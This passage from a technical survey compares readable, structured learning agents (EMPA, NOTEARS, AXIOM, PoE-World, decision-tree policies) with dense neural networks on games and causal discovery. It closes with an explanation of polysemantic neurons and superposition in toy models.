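A designer can shrink the search by building in knowledge that would hold in any world the agent might meet. Da Costa and colleagues draw on psychology, where human infants seem to start with some understanding of objects, places, agents, numbers, geometry, social groups and other people's mental states. For example, objects affect each other only on contact, while agents can respond to things at a distance. An agent with this rule can ignore nearly all pairs of objects at any moment. If two things seem to interact across a gap, it can conclude that at least one is an agent.

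Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built this kind of knowledge into a game-playing program called EMPA. EMPA received a symbolic list of the objects, their places and the events between them, so it didn't have to find objects in an image. Its designers also assumed that nothing relevant was hidden. EMPA wrote its theories in part of the Video Game Description Language, a small language for defining simple arcade games. A theory specifies how each class of object moves, what happens when two classes touch, and which class must be gone for the player to win or lose. The designers supplied 14 kinds of contact event, such as destroying, teleporting and picking up.

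With ten classes of object, more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games are possible, far more than the number of graphs on ten variables. EMPA can search these possibilities because it can learn most rules separately. An object that touches nothing moves according to its class alone, and the result of a collision depends on the two classes involved and sometimes on what the player is carrying. EMPA assumes that the same contact always has the same effect, so it can often learn a rule from a single collision. It also makes plans solely to bring about contacts it has not yet seen.

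Tsividis and colleagues used 90 games in their tests, each with four to six levels. They started from 27 games, 17 of them from an existing competition, and made the other 63 by changing objects, rules or goals. Three hundred people played six games each. All objects appeared as plain coloured blocks, so nobody could guess from a picture that a key opens a door. The researchers measured learning efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step.

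EMPA was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the games and within a factor of ten of them on 79 of the 90. Double DQN, a dense network that learns which actions pay off without modelling the game, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow, a later network of the same family, did no better on average. In one game, the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters. People and EMPA could finish it within 500 steps. Double DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million.

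The gap is weak evidence about sparse and dense models as such, because the networks started with none of EMPA's knowledge. Tsividis and colleagues say they do not regard the networks as a serious baseline. The networks were still moving at random after 1,000 actions, by which point people had usually finished. EMPA's model also accounted for only part of its success. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random exploration, it failed on about as many games as Double DQN.

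EMPA searches the programs that can be written in the language that generated the games. Da Costa objects that in more complex worlds there may be far too many such programs to search. He also objects that outside a designed game, nobody knows the language in which the world was written, so the designer cannot make sure that the right program is among the candidates. The second objection is more damaging. A huge space can be searched if it splits into small problems, as EMPA's does, but EMPA's splits that way because the designers knew how the games worked. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether their approach would do as well in worlds that match the agent's hypotheses less closely.

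### Links as adjustable numbers

Zheng and colleagues took a different route and removed the discrete choice. Their method, NOTEARS, starts with a grid W that holds a number for every possible link, so that every variable may influence every other. It looks for the W that minimises

(1/2n) × ‖X − XW‖² + λ × Σ |wᵢⱼ|

where X holds n observations of each variable. The first term is the squared error when the model predicts each variable from the others. The second penalises every link in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

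This penalty sets weak links to exactly zero. Suppose a single link would fit the data best at strength 0.03 and λ is 0.1. If the error grows as half the squared distance from 0.03, moving the link away from zero adds more to the penalty than it takes off the error, so the best value is exactly 0. A link that would fit best at 0.8 stays but shrinks to 0.7.

The graph must also be free of loops, which sounds like a yes-or-no condition. Zheng and colleagues found a smooth function that is zero only when there are none:

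h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d

Here d is the number of variables, W ∘ W squares every entry of W, exp is the matrix exponential, and tr sums the diagonal entries. The exponential sums the powers of the matrix, and the diagonal of the k-th power adds up all routes that return to their starting point in k steps. For two variables with a link of strength a in one direction and b in the other, h is 2 cosh(ab) − 2, or roughly (ab)² when the links are weak. It equals zero only if one of the links is zero. If both links have strength 1, h is about 1.09, and if one weakens to 0.1, h falls to 0.01. The function therefore has a slope that an optimiser can follow while gradually enforcing h = 0. A last step deletes all links weaker than a chosen threshold.

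In simulations with 10 to 100 variables, NOTEARS recovered graphs more accurately than a leading greedy search, especially when some variables had many links. It did no better than the greedy search on real measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in human immune cells, for which biologists accept 20 links. NOTEARS produced 16 links and the greedy search 17. Both graphs needed 22 corrections (links added, deleted or reversed) to match the accepted graph, while a graph with no links would have needed only 20.

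### How the simulated data gave the answer away

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found a likely reason for the good results in simulation. In the standard test, researchers draw a random graph, give each link a random strength and generate data from it. Each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise, so effects tend to have higher variance than their causes. A program can recover much of the causal order by sorting the variables by variance.

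An example with two variables shows how squared error uses this clue. Let A have variance 1, and let B equal A plus independent noise of variance 1, so that B has variance 2. The squared error for the arrow A → B is A's variance plus the variance left in B once A is known, or 1 + 1 = 2. The reverse arrow gives 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the method correctly chooses A → B. If we record A in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance becomes 100. The correct arrow then has an error of 101 and the wrong one 52, so the method chooses the wrong arrow even though only A's units have changed.

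Reisach and colleagues defined varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. Chance would give 0.5, and their simulated benchmarks averaged above 0.94. They wrote a deliberately simple program that sorts variables by variance and picks each variable's parents from those before it, and it performed as well as NOTEARS. When they rescaled all variables to the same variance, NOTEARS recovered neither the true graph nor the set of graphs equivalent to it. Varsortability was only 0.57 on the immune-cell data, which helps explain why success in simulation did not carry over.

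Later work supports the criticism. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) again reports extremely high agreement between variance and causal order in data simulated without rescaling. *Composable Causality* (2026) tests methods on time series, which are closer to what an agent observes, and uses the F1 score, which is 1 when a method finds all the true links and no false ones. Sorting by variance scored 0.93 on the raw data, compared with 0.99 for a relative of NOTEARS designed for time series. In one case, rescaling cut a score from 1.00 to 0.44, though scores on rescaled data stayed well above chance.

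Rescaling does not remove every accidental clue either. Reisach and colleagues showed that in simulated chains, the correlation between neighbours tends to grow along the arrows, and changing the units does not change correlations. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes a later method that sorts variables by the share of their variance that other variables can explain. That share does not depend on units either. According to *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026), real-world graphs score low on both kinds of sortability.

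The criticism applies to the squared-error score and the benchmarks, not to the smooth test for loops, which researchers continue to build on. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026), for example, proves guarantees for finite amounts of data and for some nonlinear relationships. But the early results did not show that gradient methods had solved structure learning.

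### From a sparse world to a dense network

NOTEARS goes through a fully connected model to reach a sparse one. There are serious arguments for keeping the dense model instead, even if the world is a sparse graph.

The world does look like a sparse graph. A few objects and the laws of motion account for most of what changes in a video, however many pixels it has, and learning might be impossible if every pixel had millions of interacting causes. But when dense networks get more data and parameters, their errors keep falling along a smooth curve, which suggests that there is always finer detail to learn. Both observations fit a graph in which a few nodes, called hubs, have most of the links and a long tail of other nodes have very few. In the ball game, "ball" and "paddle" would be hubs, while the tail might include a slight drag near one wall or a flicker in the display. A small graph can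 capture the hubs, but the details it leaves out limit its accuracy.

An agent that tries to learn the whole graph, including the tail, doesn't know which functions connect the nodes and can't search through all possible functions. So its designer can give each node a flexible formula with adjustable numbers, such as a small neural network, and the agent tunes those numbers. This adds many parameters.

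The agent doesn't know which links exist either, and discrete search becomes very difficult at scale. The designer therefore lets every node connect to every other with an adjustable strength, much as NOTEARS does. This makes gradient descent possible, but the model is no longer sparse.

A full Bayesian treatment would also keep a probability for every possible setting of these numbers, which is far too expensive. The usual remedy is to maximise the lower bound on the evidence by gradient descent, with approximate beliefs of some simple form. The simplest form of all is a single best guess, w, for all the numbers. If no setting is favoured in advance, the quantity to minimise is then, apart from a constant,

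−log P(d | w)

This is the ordinary loss for training a network that outputs probabilities.

Deleting weak links could make the model sparse again, but scattered zeros save little or no time on the chips that train large models, which are built for big, regular grids of numbers. The designer is left with simple nonlinear units, all linked to one another and trained by gradient descent, which is a dense neural network. On this view, a sparse learner becomes a dense network once the designer removes each obstacle to learning at scale.

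The conclusion depends on current technology. Better algorithms for Bayesian inference could let agents track their uncertainty at scale. New chips could make computation on irregular graphs fast. Discrete optimisation might improve until it can compete with gradient descent on very large models, and progress in training networks with very low-precision weights is modest evidence that this could happen. A combination of these advances could bring a learned model much closer to the structure of the world.

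### Can the result still be sparse?

This argument convincingly explains why dense training won. Each step removes a real obstacle, and the resulting agent can learn from any data without being given a list of parts. But the argument doesn't show that gradient training has to end in a dense model. Links need continuous weights only while the agent is learning. NOTEARS gives each possible link a continuous weight, penalises the weights, and then returns a graph in which most are exactly zero. OpenAI also used gradient training to produce weight-sparse language models, with some loss of accuracy.

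A learner that keeps only its single best guess at the weights can still find a sparse model. The loss reduces to −log P(d | w) only if the designer treats all weights as equally likely before seeing the data. A prior that peaks sharply at zero adds a term λ × Σ |w|, the same penalty that produces zeros in NOTEARS. The hardware argument is about cost, which gives a company a good reason not to train sparse models, but someone who needs a readable agent might accept the expense.

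The long tail is a reason to have many nodes, but not to give each node many links. A graph with a million nodes and three million links is still extremely sparse, even if a few hubs have thousands of links each. Such a graph would be hard to read, and its hubs would break any rule that limits each variable to a few parents, but it can be represented without a dense network.

Discrete search has also improved. *Embracing Discrete Search* (2025) introduced FLOP, which searches over orderings of the variables and over each variable's parents. Fixing the order prevents loops, and ten variables have only about 3.6 million orders. FLOP quickly approximates the evidence with a score that penalizes each extra parameter by half the logarithm of the number of observations. Kugler and colleagues tested it on random graphs with 50 variables and 1,000 observations. FLOP beat DirectLiNGAM, an established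 method, even though the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. On the chains with 50 equivalent graphs, DirectLiNGAM did better because FLOP found the links but could only guess their directions. These problems are much smaller than a language model, so the results do not refute the claim that discrete search fails at scale.

NOTEARS and FLOP both start from a table whose columns already stand for named variables, such as the proteins in a cell. A penalty on links can show that one column depends on three others, but it cannot combine raw pixels into a readable node, such as one that represents a ball.

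Da Costa and colleagues argue that, in their class of models, the choice of hidden variables largely determines the links, so an agent does not have to try every possible set of links. If it decides that its world contains two objects with positions and velocities, the model's building blocks already specify how position depends on velocity and how both carry over to the next moment. They cite AXIOM as a working example. They also suggest that dense networks could learn to make fast guesses about hidden states, or even about the structure, while slower explicit inference handles what needs more thought. The agent would still use the readable model to represent the world.

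In the interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, Beck makes a related case for many small models, each covering one kind of object and its interactions, which an agent can add to and reuse in new settings. He also thinks newer mathematical techniques have made Bayesian inference practical at a much larger scale, which would weaken the case for replacing full beliefs with a single best guess.

This is a good reply for worlds made of solid objects, where a designer can say in advance what a node should look like. But finding the nodes is then the hard part, and the structured approach still depends heavily on people to do it. Designers gave EMPA its objects and AXIOM its slots. Nobody has a comparable list of nodes for conversations or financial markets, and Da Costa and colleagues themselves call learning causal models at scale a "relatively open challenge".

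## How well do agents built from readable parts perform?

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a readable model doesn't have to be less accurate than an unreadable one, as many researchers assume it does. Her claim applies mainly to structured data, meaning tables whose columns already stand for something meaningful. Once someone has prepared such a table, she wrote, deep networks often do no better than much simpler models, such as short lists of if-then rules.

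One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether the police will arrest a person again after release. It uses more than 130 factors, yet a learned list of three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. Rudin also worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. After the team had corrected these problems over several rounds, the most accurate predictors were sparse models.

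In both cases, people had supplied the nodes. An agent that receives pixels isn't given features such as "number of past crimes", and it has to improve its own features while it plays. Its errors also compound, since a bad action can lead to situations for which it has even less data. Rudin grants that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, though she argues that designers can build some kinds of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Learning games from images is therefore a harder test of her claim, and AXIOM is built to do this without a neural network.

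### AXIOM's four mixture models

AXIOM consists of four mixture models. A mixture model sorts observations into clusters and keeps a probability distribution for each one, so a person can look up what a cluster contains.

The slot mixture model groups pixels into objects. Each object has a position, colour, size and velocity, and a counter for how long it has been out of sight. The identity mixture model then groups objects into types by colour and size. Two red squares count as the same type, so what AXIOM learns about one applies to the other.

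The transition mixture model stores linear motion rules that all objects share, so AXIOM can learn how one piece of fruit falls and apply the same rule to the next.

The recurrent mixture model stores snapshots of what happened to an object. Each one records the object's type, position and velocity, the type and relative position of its nearest neighbour, the agent's action, the motion rule that applied and the reward. AXIOM predicts by finding the clusters of snapshots that fit the current situation and taking the motion rule and the reward from them. In the ball game, one cluster might be "ball touching the paddle and moving down", with the bounce rule and a gain of one point.

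All four models grow in the same way. For each new observation y, AXIOM starts a new cluster if

max over clusters c of E[log P(y | c)] < log P₀(y) + log α

The left side is the average log probability of y under the cluster that fits it best. P₀(y) is the probability of y under an empty cluster, and α sets how readily the model adds clusters. For example, if P₀(y) is 0.001 and α is 0.1, AXIOM adds a cluster when y has a probability below 0.0001 under every existing cluster. Each model has a maximum number of clusters.

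Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries merging clusters of snapshots. It keeps a merger only if this lowers the expected free energy of its predictions about the reward and the next motion rule. For example, if the agent has missed the ball at three places along the bottom edge, it has three clusters that each include a lost point. Merging them gives one cluster that also covers the places in between, so AXIOM can predict a lost point where it has never missed the ball.

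When AXIOM compares candidate sequences of actions, it gives a bonus for learning that shrinks the more often each kind of snapshot has been recorded. Sequences that lead to rare events therefore score higher. In the game Explode, the expected information gain fell during training while the expected reward rose.

### Ten games that fit the model

VERSES tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten simple arcade games that its researchers designed with the help of a large language model. One of them, Bounce, resembles the Atari game Pong and the ball game in the earlier sections. The comparison agents were DreamerV3 and BBF. BBF is a neural network that learns which actions lead to reward without building a world model, and it is among the fastest learners of its kind. Each agent played each game for 10,000 steps, about 12 minutes of human play.

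Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025) repeated the tests of AXIOM and DreamerV3, but not BBF, in *Verses' AXIOM*, a report for the consultancy Soothsayer Analytics. They call their report an independent validation, although VERSES hosts it and the title page lists Agrawal as a research assistant at VERSES. The table gives the total reward over 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs, from *AXIOM* and from their repeat.

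| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, repeat | DreamerV3, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −95 | −108 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 27 | 10 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −67 | −29 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −49 | −39 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 180 | 67 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 181 | 70 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 190 | −18 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 209 | 3 |
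| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 188 | 204 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −56 | −60 |

*AXIOM* claims a reward at least on par with both networks in every game, but its own figures show AXIOM with a lower average than both in Cross and Drive. AXIOM beat both networks in six games and tied with the better one in Aviate and Jump. In the repeat, DreamerV3 also beat AXIOM in Impact, where DreamerV3's results vary a lot between runs. AXIOM's clearest wins are in Gold and Hunt, where the networks had learned almost nothing useful after 10,000 steps. With more steps, the networks improved in the games where they had looked no better than random, so the gap is mainly in learning speed.

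AXIOM is also much smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. In the repeat, AXIOM took an average of about 475 milliseconds per step and DreamerV3 about 1,030. AXIOM spends most of its time planning, and updating its model takes only about 18 milliseconds.

The main reason for caution is that the same researchers designed the agent and the games. Each object in Gameworld 10k has a single colour and moves in straight segments. Objects affect each other only on contact or at very short range, with at most one interaction per frame, and points arrive at the same moment as the event that earned them. AXIOM has nearly the same assumptions built in. In a blog post about *AXIOM*, its designers acknowledge that its success "stems precisely from this alignment".

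AXIOM was not tested on Atari games, the usual test, because researchers cannot easily change the games' colours or physics to see how an agent adapts, and because some of the games have odd features. The ball in Pong disappears periodically, for example, and in Kaboom! a penalty can register long after the mistake. But AXIOM's assumptions would fail in a world with hidden objects and delayed penalties. The results are good evidence that correct assumptions speed up learning, but they don't show much about what happens when the assumptions are wrong.

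Tests of altered versions support this reading. AXIOM normally learns how close two objects must be before they affect each other. When the designers set this distance by hand for each game, the average score rose in nine of ten games and was higher than both networks' scores in all ten. Without merging, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, where the agent has to apply what it learned in one place to others.

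The bonus for learning did less well. Removing it raised the average score in eight games, though often by less than the variation between runs. Without the bonus, the score in Cross rose from −68 to −7, the best result of any agent in that game, but the score in Bounce fell from 27 to 8. The designers explain that the bonus can send the agent into situations that are informative but lose points. With only 10,000 steps, the agent has little time to make up for those losses.

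The designers also changed the objects' shapes or colours halfway through a run. New shapes made little difference, but new colours led AXIOM to create new object types and relearn how the objects move, so its score dipped and then recovered. Because types depend on named properties, the designers could set the program in advance to identify types by shape alone, which restored its performance.

AXIOM's designers list Atari and Minecraft as goals for future work and say that an agent should eventually discover its own basic assumptions. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) cites AXIOM's scores as evidence for its approach. VERSES also claims on its *Active Inference Research* page that a robotics system without pre-training outperformed others on Habitat, Meta's robotics benchmark, but this is the company's own summary. The field is still working on small games, and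 *JAXbounce* (2026) introduces another one like Pong because research on active inference with continuous quantities lacks a common benchmark.

### World models written as short programs

A world model can also consist of program code, which anyone who knows the language can read. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) had a large language model write hundreds of short Python programs for each game. One program might state that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player left at two pixels per frame.

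The language model receives a few recorded moments of play and writes programs that would have predicted them. Each program makes predictions only about the properties it mentions and treats all values of the others as equally likely. The world model then multiplies the predictions:

P(next | history) ∝ ∏ᵢ Pᵢ(next | history)^θᵢ

Here θᵢ is the weight of program i. Suppose a player's next velocity can be −2, 0 or 2. One program with weight 1 gives these values probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another with weight 0.5 gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The combined probabilities are about 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08, so the program with more weight has more influence, but the other still affects the result. A gradient method fits the weights to the recorded play. The system then deletes programs with very low weights and repeats the whole process as new data come in.

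This is structure learning in which a neural network proposes the structure. EMPA needed a small hand-written language for game rules and a procedure to search it, whereas the language model's training already covered Python and a good deal about how games work. That makes the method flexible, but it also obscures how much the system learned from the data. The two test games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, are famous, and the language model's training text probably included descriptions of both.

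A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's. PoE-World received a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and then took at most 3,000 steps of its own. Its average score was −12.3, a loss of roughly 21 to 9. A random player scored −20.7. PPO, a standard way of training a neural-network policy, scored −21 after 100,000 steps and 17 after 20 million, and it needed more than a million steps to overtake PoE-World.

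In Montezuma's Revenge, a player scores no points until they have climbed ladders and avoided a skull to reach a key. PoE-World got the key even though its demonstration contained no scoring, while PPO still hadn't got it after 20 million steps. PoE-World also played two game variants for which it had no demonstration. It got the key on a rearranged Montezuma's Revenge map with more enemies and ladders, and it scored −13.7 in a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents.

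The comparison with WorldCoder, an earlier system, is more informative about readable parts than the comparison with PPO. WorldCoder also uses a language model and received the same demonstrations, but it writes one large program for the whole game. It scored −17 in Pong and never got the key. A language model that chose the actions directly scored −20 and didn't get the key either. So splitting the world model into small programs seems to have helped, at least in these two games.

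Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on only two Atari games because it needs a list of objects as input, and the program that extracts this list from the game's images was unreliable. They had to fix the program by hand for each game. The agent also needs a demonstration because it has no efficient way to explore. A complete world model can exceed 4,000 lines of code, far more than anyone would read before each use.

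The readable world model also helped train a neural network. After pretraining inside PoE-World's model of Pong, PPO needed 200,000 steps in the real game to beat a random player, instead of a million.

### Decision trees and tiny networks as policies

An agent without a world model can still have a readable policy. A common kind of readable policy is a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. Like graphs, such trees are hard to learn by gradient descent, because a small change in a number either leaves the chosen branch unchanged or switches it to another.

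One solution is to train a neural network first and then copy it. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, trains a decision tree on the network's recorded actions. A tree that makes small errors soon reaches situations the network never encountered, so VIPER runs the tree, records what the network would have done in those situations, and trains a new tree. It also gives more weight to situations where the wrong action would do more harm. One of its trees played a simplified version of Pong without losing, using the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle instead of pixels.

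Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, trained a tree directly. Earlier researchers had made trees trainable by replacing each yes-or-no question with a gradual one:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w · x − b)))

Here x is the list of inputs, w their weights, b the threshold and y the degree to which the answer is yes. A larger α makes the change from no to yes more abrupt. Every question uses all the inputs, so the result is a small neural network in the shape of a tree. After training, researchers kept only the input with the largest weight in each question and made the answer a strict yes or no.

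This last step can change the agent's behaviour. Suppose a node in the ball game pushes the paddle right if 0.6 × offset + 0.5 × velocity is above zero, where the offset is how far the ball is to the right of the paddle. If the ball is one unit to the right but moving left at two units per step, the sum is −0.4 and the node doesn't push the paddle right. If the node keeps only the offset, the sum is 0.6 and the paddle moves right, which is the wrong way.

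Paleja and colleagues avoided the problem by applying the strict questions during training, so people read the same policy that earned the reward. They also put a short linear formula at the end of each branch so the tree could output a steering angle or a throttle setting. In one tree for landing a spacecraft, each question and each formula used only one input.

These trees were tested in six simulated tasks, four of which involved driving. The trees matched the alternatives or beat them by up to 33% in the driving tasks, and they had between 300 and 600 times fewer parameters than the neural networks. These results support Rudin's side, and they come from agents that act rather than from fixed tables. But the trees received meaningful numbers describing the situation, which was her condition. The experiments are also several years old and don't show how trees compare with the best current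 networks.

Another approach keeps the neural network but makes it tiny. In *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) kept a car in its lane using a network of 19 control neurons and 253 connections modelled on a worm's nervous system. A less readable convolutional network first reduced the camera image to the 32 features that the control network took as input.

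Nineteen neurons are few enough to inspect one by one, but they may not have separate meanings. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, developed a way to test this in small networks, including neural circuit policies. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from the state of the task, and they treated each path through the tree as one behaviour. They then measured how much more the most informative neuron revealed about a behaviour than the next most informative one. A score near 1 would mean that each behaviour had its own neuron. Small fully connected networks scored 0.30 on simple control tasks and 0.18 on simulated walking and running. LSTMs, a type of network with memory, scored 0.23 and 0.15. So even in a small network, several neurons can represent the same behaviour.

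### Sparse networks with nameless units

Some researchers make the networks of game-playing agents sparse for efficiency rather than readability. Using fewer links can save memory and computation, and choosing the right ones can speed up learning.

*On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Davelouis, Martin and Bowling, 2025) compares sparse and dense networks on simplified versions of two Atari games. In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and in Space Invaders, a ship shoots at rows of aliens. Each network had one hidden layer. The sparse networks had 91% fewer links in that layer than the dense one, so a hidden unit received 36 of the 400 inputs in Breakout and 54 of the 600 in Space Invaders. The links came from neighbouring pixels, from pixels chosen at random, or from inputs that an algorithm selected as relevant to each other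 over time. A fourth method used a penalty on weights to decide which links to keep.

In one experiment, the hidden weights stayed at their random starting values and only the output layer learned. The dense network did best in Breakout, but networks with random links were not significantly worse. Networks with links to neighbouring pixels did worst. In Space Invaders, the order almost reversed, and networks with links to neighbouring pixels beat even the dense network. When the researchers also trained the hidden weights, networks with links to neighbouring pixels still did worst in Breakout.

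Sparse links can match or beat dense ones in these small games, but no single pattern of links works best. Sparse links also don't make the units readable, since a unit that adds up 36 pixels from random parts of the screen is no easier to name than one that adds up all 400. In Breakout, the agent whose units each covered one small area performed worst, though those units would have been the easiest to describe. These results support sparse networks as an engineering choice, but they are not evidence that readable agents perform well.

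### Large neural networks in unfamiliar games

The neural networks in these comparisons had to learn games from scratch. Since then, general-purpose models with a great deal of earlier training have started to play games they have not seen before.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. A harness is the software that passes each screen to the model, manages what the model can remember and carries out its actions. With another harness, for which OpenAI designed the memory features, the model scored 99.9%.

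The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also finds that results depend on the harness. It discusses *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 170 tasks in 34 games that is unrelated to the one VERSES designed. All 18 combinations of model and interface tested averaged below the scores of two human players. The models often made progress towards a goal without reaching it, even though the game paused while they computed their next move. Those tests predate GPT-6 Astra, so the best models may now perform better.

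These scores cannot show which design is better at learning, because the agents start with such different knowledge. AXIOM starts with a few assumptions about objects and learns everything else within 10,000 steps, while GPT-6 Astra starts with what it learned from an enormous amount of training data. The scores do weaken a common argument for structured models, that neural networks need millions of attempts to learn a new game. This is true of PPO or Double DQN when trained from scratch, but much less so of a large model that has already learned what doors, keys and enemies usually do.

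### Objects, small worlds and scale

Readable agents do best when the input already consists of objects or other named quantities. EMPA, PoE-World and the trees all received such input. AXIOM finds the objects itself, but only in games where every object is a plain shape of one colour.

Some of the advantage may come from dividing the scene into objects rather than from having a readable model. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to control a robot arm from demonstrations. It divides each camera image into 196 patches, which compete for places in seven slots. In clear scenes, some slots settle on the cube, the goal marker and the arm, while the rest cover the background. According to the paper, an ordinary network mixes information from the whole image and picks up accidental patterns, such as an object's texture varying with the position of the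 goal. Dividing the image into objects makes such patterns harder to learn. The rest of the agent can still be an unreadable neural network.

Readable models are also better suited to small worlds. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models built from objects need a lot of computation when there are many objects, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of their number. Ten objects form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. AXIOM limits the computation by considering only each object's nearest neighbour, but it then cannot directly represent an event that depends on two neighbours at once, such as a ball caught between two paddles. The survey adds that such models assume the world divides cleanly into objects, which is reasonable for a game with balls and paddles but not for water or smoke.

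Neural networks have the advantage in large and varied worlds. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3 that learned a model of Minecraft from recorded play. A person can play inside the model with a mouse and keyboard, and in one test the player could build a required shape from blocks, which was not possible in two rival models. Dreamer 4's policy also trained inside the model, without playing the real game. AXIOM's designers said their method cannot yet handle Minecraft because the game's underlying rules are harder to specify in advance.

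The choice of agent also depends on how much data is available and whether the agent can build on earlier training. At the pace of Gameworld 10k, PPO's 20 million steps in Pong would take about 400 hours of continuous play. That is easy in a simulator but often impractical for a physical robot, so a readable agent that learns in minutes could be the better choice there if its assumptions fit the task. But if someone has already trained a large network on related tasks, that network may also need only a little new data, and the readable agent then loses much of its advantage.

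## Why is a single unit of a dense network hard to read, and how hard is it?

The obvious place to start inspecting a large network is a single unit, usually called a neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google developed in 2014, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that ask a server for a web page) and Korean text.

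For several years the leading explanation for polysemanticity has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* objects that people often confuse this hypothesis with the observed polysemanticity, which can have other causes.

### Five features in two dimensions

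Elhage and colleagues set out the hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with a very small network. Its input x is a list of n features, which are properties a network might need to represent, such as "there is a cat". The network squeezes them into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over many inputs

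Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and column i of W is the direction that represents it in the lower-dimensional space. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active. When they were always active, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

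A simplified version shows why. Suppose that all five features are equally important and that each is either on (1) or off (0). Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. If each direction has a squared length of 1.447, a feature that is on adds these amounts to the readings before the constant b:

its own reading: 1.447

each neighbour's reading: 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447

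each of the other two readings: 1.447 × cos 144° = −1.171

The unwanted amounts are called interference. With b = −0.447, the network recovers any single feature perfectly. The feature's own reading is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, its neighbours read 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the function max(0, ·) sets the negative readings to zero.

The outputs are wrong when two features are active at once. If the features are neighbours, each comes out as 1.447 instead of 1, for a total squared error of 0.4. If they are not neighbours, each pushes the other below zero, so both come out as 0, and the inactive feature between them comes out as 0.447. The total squared error is then 2.2.

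The alternative is to store two features separately and guess a constant value for each of the other three. This table compares the average loss of the two arrangements, assuming the features are independent.

| How often each feature is on | Two features stored separately | Five features in a pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.51 |

Overlap between features works well when the features are rarely active at the same time. Hinton and colleagues had found the same trade-off with their overlapping circles, which locate a ball on a screen well only if the screen is not crowded.

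The pentagon also explains why single units would be hard to read. If feature 1 points along the first of the two units, that unit is positive for features 1, 2 and 5 and negative for 3 and 4. Rotating the whole pentagon gives each unit a different mixture without changing the loss, so there is no reason to expect the mixture to make sense. This part of the argument is weaker for real neurons, because most layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, while the two squeezed units have none. Rotating the directions in such a layer would change what it computes, so training can favor lining features up with neurons.

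### What overlap buys

Two dimensions have room for few nearly perpendicular directions, but the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling m halves this measure of interference.

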